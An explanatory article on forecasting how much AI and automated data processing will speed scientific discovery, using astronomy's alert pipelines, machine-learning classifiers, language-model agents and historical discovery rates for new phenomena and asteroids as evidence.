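# Forecasting how much AI and cheap data processing will speed up scientific discovery, with astronomy as the main case

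## Decide what counts as a discovery and how to measure its rate

Forecasting scientific discovery means estimating how many new things a field will find each year, and how a new instrument or method will change that number. The question is timely because computers now search scientific data far faster than people can, and artificial intelligence (AI) makes some of the judgments that people used to make in those searches. Astronomy suits this kind of forecasting because its discoveries have recorded dates and sky positions, official bodies keep lists of them, and most of the data are public. Even in astronomy, two careful forecasts for the same telescope can differ a hundredfold if one counts flashes of light and the other counts kinds of exploding star. Choosing what to count requires some knowledge of how an observation becomes a catalogue entry.

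### From exposure to catalogue

When a star in a distant galaxy explodes as a supernova, a survey (a programme that observes a large part of the sky, or many targets, in a uniform way) can detect it by photographing the galaxy repeatedly. At the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, each exposure lasts about 30 seconds, and the software is allowed 60 seconds for the first round of processing. It removes the instrument's effects on the image, calibrates brightness and position, and subtracts an older reference image of the same patch of sky. The subtraction cancels anything that stayed the same and leaves a residue where something brightened, faded or moved. A residue above about five times the noise triggers an alert, a packet of data with the new measurement, up to a year of earlier measurements and some small cut-out images.

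Many of the residues are artefacts, caused by cosmic rays hitting the detector, misaligned images or faulty subtraction. In a draft description of its alert system, Rubin Observatory (2026) notes that artefacts in this kind of search may outnumber real sources by ten to one, so separating the two requires its own step.

*The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining steps. Alerts go to brokers, services that add information to each one and let astronomers filter the stream. An astronomer looking for supernovae might reject every alert that coincides with a catalogued star. The sources that pass are candidates, and somebody has to look through them. Promising ones go onto the Transient Name Server, the official register of the International Astronomical Union. Astronomers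 then do follow-up, which means observing a candidate further, often with another telescope, to establish what it is. For a supernova, they usually take a spectrum, which spreads the light out by wavelength and reveals the type of explosion. The candidate becomes a confirmed object once a recognised catalogue accepts the result. A paper about it may appear months or years later.

Other processing runs on longer schedules. Within 24 hours, Rubin's software links detections from separate images into the tracks of moving objects such as asteroids. Once a year, it reprocesses every image taken since the survey began and stacks them, which reveals sources too faint to detect in any single exposure.

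### Where machine learning and agents do the work

Machine learning uses example data to build a model that makes predictions about new data, instead of relying on rules that a programmer writes by hand. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which are long chains of simple mathematical functions. Training adjusts the numbers in these functions.

Conventional software still does most of the calibration and subtraction. Machine learning is used to sort real signals from artefacts, and Rehemtulla and colleagues report classifiers with better than 99% accuracy for this task. They say one could call the problem solved, but even a classifier that is 99% accurate can let through many artefacts when they far outnumber real signals. Suppose a night holds 1,000 real signals and 10,000 artefacts, and the classifier misjudges 1% of each. It keeps 990 real signals and lets 100 artefacts through.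 Its completeness, the share of real objects that a search finds, is 99%, but its purity, the share of candidates that prove to be real, is only 91%.

Astronomers have since used machine learning to automate later steps in the chain. The Bright Transient Survey uses the Zwicky Transient Facility, a robotic survey in California, to find bright supernovae. One model, BTSbot, picks out the likely ones. Other software reports them and books time on a robotic spectrograph, and a second model reads the spectrum and posts the supernova's type. Supernova 2023tyk went from discovery to posted classification without any human action. Since then, BTSbot has requested spectra of more than 200 supernovae of one common type, Ia, and the second model has classified them. The survey took more than five years to reach this point, and the full chain works only for bright objects. The benefit is mainly speed.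 *The BTSbot-nearby discovery of SN 2024jlf* (2025) compares nearby supernovae and finds that spectra requested by people tend to come about a day after discovery, because people look at the candidates the next morning. Automated requests can cut that delay by a factor of ten.

Language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. An agent is a language model that plans a task and runs other software to carry it out. So far, language models' slowness has been a disadvantage in the fastest part of the chain. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini fifteen worked examples per survey and had it sort real signals from artefacts. It averaged 93% accuracy and wrote a readable reason for each classification, whereas conventional image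 classifiers commonly exceed 98% but return only a number. Those classifiers take milliseconds per image, while a large language model takes several seconds. At three seconds each, the ten million alerts that astronomers expect from Rubin every night would occupy about a thousand copies of the model for eight hours. Stoppa and colleagues estimated the cost at thousands of dollars a night, but that price is out of date because they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. They suggested using a fast classifier for the first pass and a language model for the odd cases, which would still make sense at a lower price.

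It is unclear whether such models can flag their own mistakes. In that study, Gemini's low scores for its own explanations matched its errors well. But *AstroAlertBench* (2026) found that leading models can be more accurate than humans and still often miss their own errors. The benchmark's task, naming the class of object, is harder, and every model tested struggled to tell active galactic nuclei (galaxy centres where a black hole is swallowing gas) from variable stars. Telling them apart may require a history of brightness more than an image.

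Agents have been used more at the two ends of the chain, including for planning before the exposure. *MAASAI* (Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that control telescopes and others that review requests for observing time. In *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026), 102 teams entered systems that had to run a simulated survey despite instrument faults and lost data. The leading teams used numerical methods to plan exposures and language models to interpret operational information and support longer-term decisions.

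AI agents can do some of the reading and scheduling between an alert and the follow-up observations. In *Toward Autonomous Radio Follow-up of Multi-messenger Transients with RADAR*, Hategan-Marandiuc, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract measurements from the circulars in which astronomers announce their observations. The best model got every measurement right in 79% of circulars, so a person would have to correct about one in five. The same system turns a plain English request into an observing schedule for the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico.

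Once the data are collected, agents write code, fit models and draft papers. They seem to do this best when they have good tools. Riggi and colleagues built a system that hands specialised work to existing astronomical software. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines purity and completeness, it scored 0.88 at sorting radio sources by shape, against 0.37 for a general commercial model. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an astronomer describes an agent that tried out analysis models far faster than one scientist could. The astronomer's job shifted to interpreting results, choosing what to try next and judging when to stop.

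Today's data processing depends on earlier work to digitize, standardize and share astronomical data. *AI Reaches for the Stars* (Offner, 2026) starts this history with the glass photographic plates of the nineteenth century, which were hard to transport and belonged to observers with little reason to lend them. The International Astronomical Union urged everyone in 1982 to adopt one file format, FITS, which is still the default, and astronomy had gone digital by the mid-1990s. Funders then pushed for open software and public archives. A new search of old data therefore takes computing time and someone's attention, but no telescope time. Some recent gains also come from ordinary engineering. Hategan-Marandiuc and colleagues made one of their calculations 40 times faster by running its parts in parallel, without machine learning. A forecaster who attributes all improvements in data processing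 to AI will overstate AI's contribution.

### Candidates, confirmed objects, new kinds and explanations

People use the word discovery for at least four things. A candidate is a signal that a search has flagged as a possible object or event but nobody has confirmed. A confirmed object is a candidate that a recognised catalogue has accepted after further observation or statistical validation. A new kind of phenomenon is a previously unknown class of object or event, such as pulsars in 1967. An explanation is an account of why something in the sky behaves as it does.

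The number of candidates and the number of confirmed discoveries can grow at very different rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey produces 10,000 candidates a year. Astronomers have telescope time to follow up 1,000 of them, and half of those are real. Ten years later, a larger camera and an automated search produce a million candidates a year. Follow-up time has doubled, and because sorting has improved, nine in ten of the targets are real.

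| Number per year | First year | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times |
| Confirmed objects | 500 | 1,800 | 3.6 times |
| New kinds of phenomenon | 1 | 1 | none |
| Explanations | 1 | 1 | none |

All four lines describe the same decade. Using different lines, an observatory could claim a hundredfold acceleration and a sceptic could claim stagnation, both with correct numbers.

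Discoveries of new kinds stay flat in this example because the automated search learned from known supernovae and passes over anything that looks different. Real searches can also look for outliers. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (Ting, 2025) points out that many breakthroughs began as outliers in survey data, including fast radio bursts (millisecond radio flashes that fitted no known category) and 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system. A model can learn how probable each observation would be if it came from ordinary objects and flag those below some threshold, so it needs no examples of what it is looking for. Rehemtulla and colleagues caution that most studies of such methods have used simulated data and have not tested them on a live alert stream.

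The rate of rare events is also hard to measure. At one new kind a year, a decade yields about ten, give or take three from chance alone, so a true 30% rise in the rate would be very hard to detect over that span.

Explanations are worse, since they often have no clear date. Sokol (2026), in *The Last Astronomers*, describes a glass plate from March 1934 on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert, working at Harvard, marked 431 galaxies in the centre of the Coma Cluster. Her count helped to show that the cluster held more mass than anyone could see. Vera Rubin came across the data in the early 1950s and much later found firmer evidence for this unseen mass, now called dark matter. A forecaster could date that discovery to any of several decades.

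One workable substitute is to count new concepts as they enter the literature. *AstroMLab 5* (2025) says a concept has emerged once five papers have used it, and finds 190 new concepts between 2015 and 2025. That is about 17 a year, and together they make up about 2% of the whole vocabulary. But many of them are machine-learning methods, so the count includes new research methods as well as new knowledge of the sky.

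Some good work adds nothing to any of these counts. Sokol reports that the Harvard astronomer Alyssa Goodman used ChatGPT to solve in minutes a data-fitting problem that her group had been stuck on for years. She says the resulting map of how a galaxy's spiral arms move is 100 times better than any before it. The map contains no new object or kind of object, and it offers no explanation yet.

### Rate, total and doubling time

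The discovery rate is the number of discoveries of a stated type per year. The cumulative count is the total so far, such as the number of known exoplanets (planets that orbit other stars). A growing total can make a field look like it is improving even when its discovery rate is constant. For example, a field that confirms 100 objects every year reaches a record total each year.

When a rate grows by the same proportion each year, its growth is exponential: R(t) = R₀ × e^(rt), where R₀ is the starting rate, t the time in years and r the growth rate. The doubling time T, the time the quantity takes to double, is then

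T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

With only two measurements, N₁ and N₂, taken t years apart, the growth rate is r = ln(N₂/N₁) / t. In the invented decade, the number of candidates doubles every 1.5 years and the number of confirmed objects every 5.4 years. The number of new kinds of phenomenon does not grow, so it has no doubling time.

*Computational Astrophysics, Data Science & AI/ML in Astronomy* (2025) reports that the number of refereed astronomy papers with "machine learning" in the abstract rose from 14 in 2002 to 824 in 2021, a factor of 58.9 in 19 years. The natural logarithm of 58.9 is 4.08, so r is 4.08 / 19, or 0.214 per year, and the doubling time is 3.2 years. The same source fits an exponential curve to the yearly counts and reports a doubling time of just over two years. If the count had doubled every two years from 14, it would have reached about 10,000 by 2021. The most likely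 reason the two estimates differ is that growth sped up late in the period and the fit gives more weight to the large recent values. The choice of method matters for a forecast because, over the next ten years, a doubling time of two years means growth of 32 times, while one of 3.2 years means less than nine.

### How counts mislead

Results often come out in batches. In slides presented in May, Rubin Observatory (2026) described a 90-day campaign that processed about 30,000 exposures taken between April 2025 and January 2026. A plot of the finds by release date would show more than eight months of observations at once, then a gap. Averaging over a full release cycle smooths this out. The observatory also said that alerts would rise roughly tenfold, because it was about to add reference images for more of the sky. The system detects changes by subtracting a reference image from a new one,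 so it can't search areas that have no reference image. To account for this, a forecaster has to divide the number of alerts by the area of sky that the system could search.

A discovery may be published years after the observation was made. Astronomers announced the first fast radio burst in 2007, from data that a telescope had recorded in 2001. Research on stored data is common. Offner notes that in every year since 2003, more than half of the papers based on the Hubble Space Telescope have used archival data. By searching faster, AI can work through the backlog, the discoverable objects already in stored data, and raise the number of discoveries for a few years. After that, new finds depend on the data inflow, the observations that arrive each year. Plotting discoveries by publication date alone makes the temporary rise look permanent.

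Definitions also change. The number of planets in the solar system fell from nine to eight in 2006 because the International Astronomical Union redefined the word planet. The word candidate also varies in meaning. Stoppa and colleagues apply it to everything that image subtraction detects, including artefacts, while Rehemtulla and colleagues, writing in the same journal two months later, keep it for sources that have passed an astronomer's filter. A graph that took its early points from one usage and its late points from the other would be worthless. A graph that ignored a change of detection threshold would be too, since anyone can get more candidates by accepting fainter signals and a lower purity.

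Lists of great discoveries are probably the worst data for measuring the rate of discovery, though they are the most tempting to use. Recent cases come to mind more easily, so a list can show an acceleration that didn't happen. Ting's examples of outliers, chosen to illustrate a point about surveys, include one announced in 2007 and four between 2017 and 2025, which would be a fourfold acceleration if read as a time series. Other lists undercount recent discoveries because recognition takes time. In the *AstroMLab 5* count, for example, concepts from 2024 and 2025 have had little chance to gather their five papers. The remedy in both cases is to write down the rule for inclusion before looking at the dates, and to leave out the years too recent to judge.

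### How far AI has spread in astronomy

Published figures run from about one paper in twenty to nearly nine in ten, depending on what the researchers measured.

The newest and highest estimate comes from Saad and Ting (2026), *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*. They counted words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "underscore", in the full text of 207,111 papers. They used papers from before 2020 to measure the normal frequency of these words, and 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a language model as examples of assisted prose. They estimate that 20% of astronomy papers carried a trace of a language model in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Authors disclosed such use in only 0.81% of the 2025 papers.

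The estimate is weakest in its comparison with a world without language models, which nobody can observe after 2022. Saad and Ting get 54% by assuming that the words would have kept becoming more common, as they did before 2020. If that growth had stopped in 2020, the figure would be about 80%. It is at least 36% in every variant they ran, so the rise itself looks solid. However, this is a rise in assisted writing. Almost all authors who disclose their use mention grammar, clarity or language editing, and using a model only for code or ideas would not show up in the prose.

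The figures for work closer to discovery are older and smaller. Offner cites a 2024 American Astronomical Society survey in which 48% of nearly 500 astronomers had used AI to program and 33% had used it to write. She also says that formal use of AI for data analysis grew tenfold over a decade. Ting finds that deep learning appeared in about 5% of astronomy papers by 2025, roughly the same share as older kinds of machine learning.

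A forecast of discovery should start from the analysis figures, but these can be too low, because counting papers can miss tools built into a telescope's software. For example, every alert in the Zwicky Transient Facility's public stream already carries machine-learned scores, even if the paper that later reports the supernova doesn't mention them.

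## Learn from past instruments how steeply discovery rose

Astronomers have adopted powerful new tools many times, and dated records of their discoveries go back to 1801. A forecaster can use these records to estimate how much a new tool raises the discovery rate and how long the rise takes. The estimates differ greatly between new kinds of phenomenon and new examples of a known kind.

### New kinds of phenomenon

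In *Physicists and astronomy* (1981), the astronomer Martin Harwit listed 43 phenomena that he expected most astronomers to name as the main contents of the universe. The list runs from stars and planets, known since antiquity, to discoveries of the early 1970s such as gamma-ray bursts. Each phenomenon had to feature prominently in textbooks and reference works. Harwit dated each one by the first unambiguous published report, even if a telescope had detected it earlier or nobody could explain it until later. He also counted it as a discovery when astronomers realised that a known class was really two, as with novae and supernovae in 1934. The full histories are in his book *Cosmic Discovery* (1981, reissued 2019).

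Harwit then worked out how old the necessary technology was at the time of each discovery. Most of the discoveries made between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of the technique that made them possible, and none came from an instrument more than 25 years old. He concluded that a new instrument soon exhausts its capacity for discovery. Astronomers keep using it to study known phenomena, but to find new kinds they usually have to improve its sensitivity or resolution by orders of magnitude. For example, radio astronomers found quasars once they could distinguish details about a second of arc across. They could not find superluminal sources, which appear to expand faster than light, until 1971, when they could see details a thousand times finer.

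Some of this closeness in time is unavoidable. Nobody can discover an X-ray star before there are X-ray telescopes, and if powerful techniques arrive every few years, the latest one will usually be recent when something new is discovered. Harwit's finding concerns timing, but a forecaster needs the rate of discovery, which can be roughly calculated from his dates. Eight of the 43 discoveries fall between 1929 and 1953, and 14, or 1.75 times as many, fall in the next 25 years. If the true rate had been constant, chance alone would still put 14 or more of those 22 discoveries in the later period about one time in seven. Starting the later period in 1962 gives 13 discoveries in 13 years, against 15 in the previous 62, which is a fourfold rise in the rate, but this means choosing the window after seeing where the dates cluster.

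Harwit's list also counts each phenomenon as one, whether it is the expansion of the universe or flare stars. Harwit used the list to estimate how many phenomena remain to be found, but Fabian (2009) objected in *Serendipity in Astronomy* that the phenomena don't all have the same weight.

### Sensitivity and discovery in radio astronomy

Radio astronomy is a better test because it began in 1933 and its instruments improved at a measured rate. *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2009) reported that radio telescopes had become 100,000 times more sensitive since 1940, with sensitivity doubling every three years. But a 100,000-fold rise over those 69 years works out to one doubling every 4.2 years. The three-year figure does match a related measure. *The Exploration of the Unknown* (Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, 2004) found that the faintest radio source detected had become about a million times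 fainter over 60 years, which is a factor of two every three years. The capability of radio telescopes therefore grew somewhere between fivefold and tenfold per decade.

Wilkinson and colleagues also listed 17 key discoveries at metre and centimetre wavelengths. One dates from the 1930s, three from the 1940s, one from the 1950s, six from the 1960s, four from the 1970s, none from the 1980s and two from the 1990s.

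Discoveries clearly did not keep pace with sensitivity. If the discovery rate had risen in proportion, the three discoveries of the 1940s would have become something like 300,000 in the 1990s on the faster curve. A logarithmic relation fits far better. Seventeen discoveries over about six factors of ten in sensitivity is roughly three for each factor of ten:

N ≈ 3 × log₁₀(S)

where N is the cumulative number of discoveries and S is sensitivity relative to the start. When S grows exponentially, log S grows in a straight line, so this formula predicts a constant number of discoveries per decade. From the 1940s to the 1990s the average was 2.7. The actual counts look lumpier than that, with six in one decade and none in another, but a constant rate would produce at least this much scatter roughly one time in eight. On this evidence, exponential improvement in the instrument bought a steady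 trickle of new kinds of phenomenon.

Wilkinson and colleagues call their list short, and they compiled it while arguing for a new telescope, the Square Kilometre Array. It also predates the first fast radio burst, so it may undercount discoveries from recent decades. Sensitivity may also be the wrong measure. They noted what made each discovery possible, and they listed sensitivity for only two of the 17, the cosmic microwave background and the measured size of a gamma-ray burst's fireball. Most of the others needed sharper images, faster sampling in time or a new range of frequencies. Still, the largest radio telescopes of their day made most of the discoveries.

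How people used the telescopes may also explain part of the slowdown. In the first 30 years, most discoveries came from special-purpose instruments. Later they came mainly from large shared telescopes, where an astronomer typically proposes a small, well-defined problem, a committee awards a few hours, and standard software processes the data. Wilkinson and colleagues think this works poorly when nobody yet knows what the problem is.

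### Growth, ceilings and renewal

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a general explanation for why capability can grow exponentially for so long. According to Ekers, the idea came to him in Singapore around 1948, when he was keeping his college's set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* at home while the college built a library. The stacks of volumes grew exponentially from 1665 to 1850. Price later found the same pattern in the number of known chemical elements and the number of European universities.

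Exponential growth cannot last forever. Price thought that when it reaches a ceiling, progress may become chaotic or the field may die out. The field may also reorganise or adopt a new technology and begin another period of exponential growth. Some ceilings are technical and others are financial. Fields have overcome financial ceilings by moving from individual researchers to institutes, then to national facilities and finally to international ones.

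The best example is the energy of particle accelerators, which smash particles together. M. S. Livingston and J. P. Blewett plotted it from 1930 onwards. Each design improved exponentially for a while and then levelled off, and a new design took over. A line drawn across the tops of these curves is also exponential, rising by a factor of ten billion in 60 years, or one doubling every 1.8 years.

The overall speed depends on how often new designs arrive and how much each one adds. If a new design arrives every τ years and multiplies the ceiling by k, the doubling time is

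T = τ × ln 2 / ln k

A tenfold improvement every six years gives the accelerator doubling time of 1.8 years. Extending such a curve into the future assumes that somebody will invent the next design on time. Radio astronomers made one such design change in the 1980s, when they moved from huge single dishes to arrays of smaller ones. By 2004, Wilkinson and colleagues warned that receivers were close to their fundamental limits and that most further gains would have to come from more collecting area, which is expensive.

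These curves have two limits as a basis for forecasting discovery. First, they measure what a machine can do, and a ten-billion-fold gain in capability did not produce ten billion times as many new particles. Second, they cover only fields that survived. Ekers draws from Price what he calls a rather simplified conclusion: any field that stopped growing exponentially has died, so all active fields are still growing. If that is even partly true, anyone who looks for exponential growth in a flourishing field will find it.

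### Two centuries of asteroids

The yearly counts of new asteroids measure how fast people find more members of a known class. The IMCCE, the French institute that computes the positions of solar system bodies, has published these counts for each year since 1801. The averages below come from its *Asteroids*, whose counts include objects that still await confirmation.

Giuseppe Piazzi found the first asteroid, Ceres, on 1 January 1801 while correcting a star catalogue. He noticed that one of the "stars" shifted from night to night. Three more followed by 1807, and then nobody found another until 1845. Observers found about five a year between 1851 and 1870, and about eleven a year in the 1870s. The rate doubled without a change of detector, since observers were still searching by eye.

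Photography came to asteroid searches in 1891, when Max Wolf of Heidelberg compared three successive photographic plates and spotted an object that had moved. A long exposure could also reveal an asteroid, because it left a short trail while the stars stayed as points. Photography about doubled the discovery rate in its first decade, from 8.3 a year in 1881–1890 to 15.9 in the ten years after 1891, and about tripled it by the second, to 27.1. The second-decade rate was 2.5 times that of the 1870s, a better decade for searching by eye than the 1880s. According to Marsden (1996), in *From Telescope to MPC*, Heidelberg took a little over a decade to overtake the leading visual programme, and photographic discoveries outnumbered all visual ones about five years later.

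The yearly average reached 64 asteroids in the 1930s, fell sharply during the Second World War and was only 21 in the 1950s. The count then jumped to 1,851 in 1960, compared with seven the year before and eight the year after. The jump came from the first Palomar–Leiden survey, in which astronomers in California and the Netherlands systematically searched photographic plates for faint asteroids. They repeated the survey three times in the 1970s, and each time the count rose sharply and fell back.

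Astronomers then began using electronic detectors called charge-coupled devices (CCDs), the kind of light-sensitive chip later used in digital cameras. In 1984, the Spacewatch telescope in Arizona became the first to use one for an asteroid survey, according to *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (Jedicke, Granvik and colleagues, 2015). From 1989, it used a larger chip to scan each strip of sky three times, about half an hour apart, and software picked out whatever had moved. In 1990, Spacewatch reported the first discovery made by software.

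The average count rose from 528 a year in 1974–1983 to 1,164 a year in 1985–1994, a factor of 2.2. Excluding two exceptional years in the earlier period, 1977 and 1981, raises the factor to four. The new detectors don't explain all of the increase. By 1995 Marsden could find only 33 CCD discoveries among the 6,465 asteroids with permanent numbers. Numbering lags years behind discovery, but photography evidently still accounted for a large share of discoveries.

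The steep rise came with LINEAR, a survey in New Mexico that began routine work in March 1998. It used one-metre telescopes and detectors that needed almost no time to read out an image. Its software compared five images of the same field, subtracting their median from their sum to remove everything that had stayed still, then searched what was left for objects moving in roughly straight lines. LINEAR could cover several thousand square degrees in a night. Spacewatch had covered about 200 in a month, though it reached fainter objects. The yearly count of discoveries rose from 4,963 in 1997 to 48,129 in 2000, a 9.7-fold increase, or one doubling every eleven months.

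After 2000 the rate stopped growing. It averaged 42,600 a year from 2000 to 2009 and 31,100 from 2011 to 2018, with one high year, 2010, in between. A forecaster who fitted an exponential to the three steep years would have expected the rate to grow about 1,900-fold between 2000 and 2010.

### How much of the asteroid jump came from the way people counted

Marsden, who directed the Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for asteroid observations, instead counted provisional designations, the labels that new finds receive. There were 32,768 by 1979, while IMCCE's yearly figures up to that year total only about 9,200. Most of the gap probably comes from asteroids that received a new label each time somebody rediscovered them. IMCCE's low figures for the middle of the twentieth century therefore understate discovery in those years, and the contrast with 1960 was smaller than the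 raw figures suggest. The early photographic figures are more reliable, since Marsden says that almost every object designated in those days soon received a number.

His count also makes the later jump look smaller. The number of designations rose from 65,536 in 1991 to 93,032 by the middle of 1995, or roughly 7,000 a year, and the rate in 2000 was seven times that.

An even larger complication is that an object seen on only one night generally received no designation. In 1995 Spacewatch alone was making such one-night detections at a rate of more than 60,000 a year, which is higher than the whole world's official count for 2000. Some must have been the same asteroid seen on different nights, but the telescope was still finding far more candidates than anyone could follow up. LINEAR and its successors covered the sky so quickly that they tended to detect an object again in the normal course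 of the survey. Jedicke and colleagues say that by 2015 the surveys were detecting most slow-moving asteroids above a certain brightness several times a month, with no need for separate follow-up. At least part of the jump in the official count therefore came from confirming more of the objects that were detected.

### The cases side by side

The table puts the cases on one scale. Where a row compares averages over two periods, the number of years runs from the midpoint of the first period to the midpoint of the second. The doubling time assumes a steady growth rate that would produce the same multiple over those years.

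| Case | Before | After | Multiple | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds, all astronomy (Harwit) | 0.32 a year, 1929–53 | 0.56 a year, 1954–78 | 1.75 | 25 | 31 years |
| New kinds, radio (Wilkinson and colleagues) | 0.2 a year, 1940–59 | 0.5 a year, 1960–79 | 2.5 | 20 | 15 years |
| New kinds, radio, later period | 0.5 a year, 1960–79 | 0.1 a year, 1980–99 | 0.2 | 20 | falling |
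| Asteroids, photography, first decade | 8.3 a year, 1881–90 | 15.9 a year, 1892–1901 | 1.9 | 11 | 12 years |
| Asteroids, photography, second decade | 8.3 a year, 1881–90 | 27.1 a year, 1902–11 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 years |
| Asteroids, first electronic detectors | 528 a year, 1974–83 | 1,164 a year, 1985–94 | 2.2 | 11 | 10 years |
| Asteroids, automated surveys, single years | 4,963 in 1997 | 48,129 in 2000 | 9.7 | 3 | 11 months |
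| Asteroids, automated surveys, averages | 2,290 a year, 1988–97 | 42,600 a year, 2000–09 | 19 | 12 | 2.8 years |
| Radio sensitivity (capability only) | 1 in 1940 | 100,000 in 2009 | 100,000 | 69 | 4.2 years |
| Accelerator energy (capability only) | 1 in 1930 | 10 billion, 60 years later | 10 billion | 60 | 1.8 years |

The two rows for automated surveys describe the same change, but one multiple is twice the other because the baselines differ. Forecasters who cite a historical multiple should say which years they are comparing.

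The asteroid record also shows a longer delay than Harwit's five years, with fourteen years between the first electronic detector in a survey and the steep rise in discoveries. This is probably because one good detection can establish a new kind of phenomenon, so a single group with a prototype may be enough, whereas finding more objects of a known class each year takes large detectors, fast computers, dedicated telescopes and funding.

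### Krauss on tools across the sciences

Alexander Krauss, a researcher in London and Barcelona who studies how science works, has made the broadest recent case that tools drive discovery. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries from all fields, including every one that won a Nobel Prize. They commonly follow soon after somebody creates a new tool. About one in six involved a reported stroke of luck, but Krauss argues that the tool explains much of the luck, because other researchers with the same tool could have made the same finding. One of the examples is the spectrograph that revealed the first planet outside the solar system. (Wilkinson and colleagues give that distinction to the Arecibo radio telescope, which found planets around a pulsar in 1991. Even the firsts on these lists depend on who is counting.)

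Krauss (2026) reports in *Discovery tools* that 149 of 533 Nobel-winning discoveries between 1901 and 2022 were themselves methods or instruments. Krauss also identified the ten tools that researchers used most often to make prizewinning discoveries, including the electron microscope and PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA. Each led to at least four such discoveries. The tools' inventors were usually trying to get around a limitation of an existing tool, and most spent very little. PCR, for example, cost a few hundred dollars to develop.

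For a forecast about AI, the most interesting of the ten is modern statistics, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s with little more than a calculator. At least one of the great tools of discovery was therefore a way of analysing data rather than an instrument for collecting it.

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, found that a quarter of major discoveries since 1900 were made without at least one part of the textbook method of observing, experimenting and testing hypotheses. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) found that, among more than three million articles, the share whose main contribution was a new method doubled between 1980 and 2019. Neither result gives a rate of discovery. The studies establish that new tools tend to come before discoveries, but not how many extra discoveries a typical new tool produces, which a forecaster also needs to know.

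### What the historical cases leave out

Harwit and Krauss both start from successful discoveries and look back at the tools behind them, so their method cannot show how often a new tool leads to nothing. Suppose scientists build 100 new instruments, and 20 of them lead to a major discovery within five years. A study that starts from those discoveries would find that all 20 promptly followed a new instrument, but it would miss the 80 instruments that led to none in that time. A forecast about the next instrument needs the success rate across all 100, which is one in five. The only way to get that rate is to list instruments when scientists build them and then wait to see which ones lead to discoveries.

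This problem affects the asteroid series less, because the series includes the bad years as well as the good ones. But an instrument's own tally still overstates what it added to the total, since other surveys would have found some of the same asteroids. Jedicke and colleagues report that LONEOS, a survey in Arizona, became less productive as larger telescopes competed with it, and it closed in 2008. Spacewatch moved from searching to follow-up for similar reasons.

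The effects of money and people are harder to separate from those of technology. NASA increased its funding for asteroid searches in the late 1990s, partly because a comet had hit Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 it set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre. Jedicke and colleagues attribute the rise in discoveries to both this funding and the cheaper, better detectors that arrived at the same time. The yearly counts are not enough to determine how much each contributed. The Palomar–Leiden survey suggests that organised effort could account for a large share, since it produced a spike in discoveries using photographic plates, almost 70 years after Wolf first used them.

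Who does the research matters as well. Harwit found that physicists made two-thirds of the major post-war discoveries in observational astronomy although they were less than a third of the workforce. That makes physicists at least four times as productive per person as the rest, but they also tended to arrive with new instruments, so the effects of background and instruments overlap. *Science's greatest discoverers*, a companion study to Krauss's work on tools, found that people with degrees in two or more fields made 54% of the Nobel-winning discoveries, and that top universities account for a growing share. Researchers like these may also get new tools first.

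Historians of technology have long objected to technological determinism, the idea that tools alone determine what happens next, and radio astronomy offers some good examples in their favour. *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues, 2009), a later paper with the same title as Wilkinson's, collects discoveries that people missed although they had the equipment. In 1946 the physicist Robert Dicke had a simple receiver for measuring water vapour in the atmosphere that could have detected the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. A prediction of that radiation appeared around the same time, but nobody connected the two. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, found the radiation by accident in 1965. In 1968 the American national radio observatory turned down a proposal to look for water in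 space because, in theory, the signal would be too weak. Another group then found a strong signal with a six-metre dish.

These cases weaken Harwit's five-year rule, because the measured delay depends on which technology counts as necessary. The microwave background was discovered soon after the Bell Laboratories antenna was built, but 19 years after Dicke's receiver. But at about the time Jocelyn Bell found the first pulsars at Cambridge, Charles Schisler, a US Air Force officer in Alaska, independently found ten with a missile-warning radar. This suggests that once such equipment was running, somebody was likely to notice them. New tools probably make discoveries possible and often make them likely, but the date still depends on what people choose to look for.

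### A new instrument or a faster reader

Analysis software could act like a new telescope and reveal signals that nobody could detect before, or it could just help astronomers get through the images from existing telescopes sooner.

A practical test is how much the software extends the range of detectable signals. Fabian suggests that astronomers need to go about three times deeper to find new things, while Wilkinson and colleagues ask for at least a factor of ten. Software can sometimes achieve this by adding exposures together. Adding N exposures improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of N, so it takes nine exposures to go three times deeper and a hundred to go ten times deeper. For an asteroid of unknown orbit, the computer has to try many possible paths, shifting and adding the images for each one, which nobody could do by eye. Wilkinson and colleagues count better imaging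 algorithms among the causes of the million-fold improvement in radio astronomy, along with bigger dishes and quieter receivers.

Sometimes a discovery is already in the data. Fabian recounts that an X-ray instrument observed the Crab Nebula just before the Cambridge group found the first pulsars. Its data contained pulses from the neutron star at the nebula's centre, but nobody did the analysis needed to detect them until later. The right software would have revealed a new kind of phenomenon at the time, without new hardware.

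The asteroid record offers a fairly clean example of the effect of faster data processing. In 1990, one survey began using software to find asteroids, a job people had done by flicking between photographs. The number discovered worldwide each year rose from 882 in 1989 to 1,229 in 1990 and 1,481 in 1991. Because only one survey used the software, these figures are little evidence of its full potential, but there was no tenfold jump until 1998, when larger programmes began using similar software to search far more of the sky.

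Most of the machine learning now used in surveys looks like this second case. The classifiers that sort Rubin's or Zwicky's alerts receive only signals that have already crossed a fixed threshold, so they save human time but don't help the telescope detect fainter objects. Searches for outliers and methods that look for signals below the threshold are more like new instruments. A forecaster should therefore be wary of using LINEAR's tenfold rise as a precedent for AI on a telescope whose flow of data stays the same. LINEAR combined its software with new detectors, new money and more than ten times as much sky to search.

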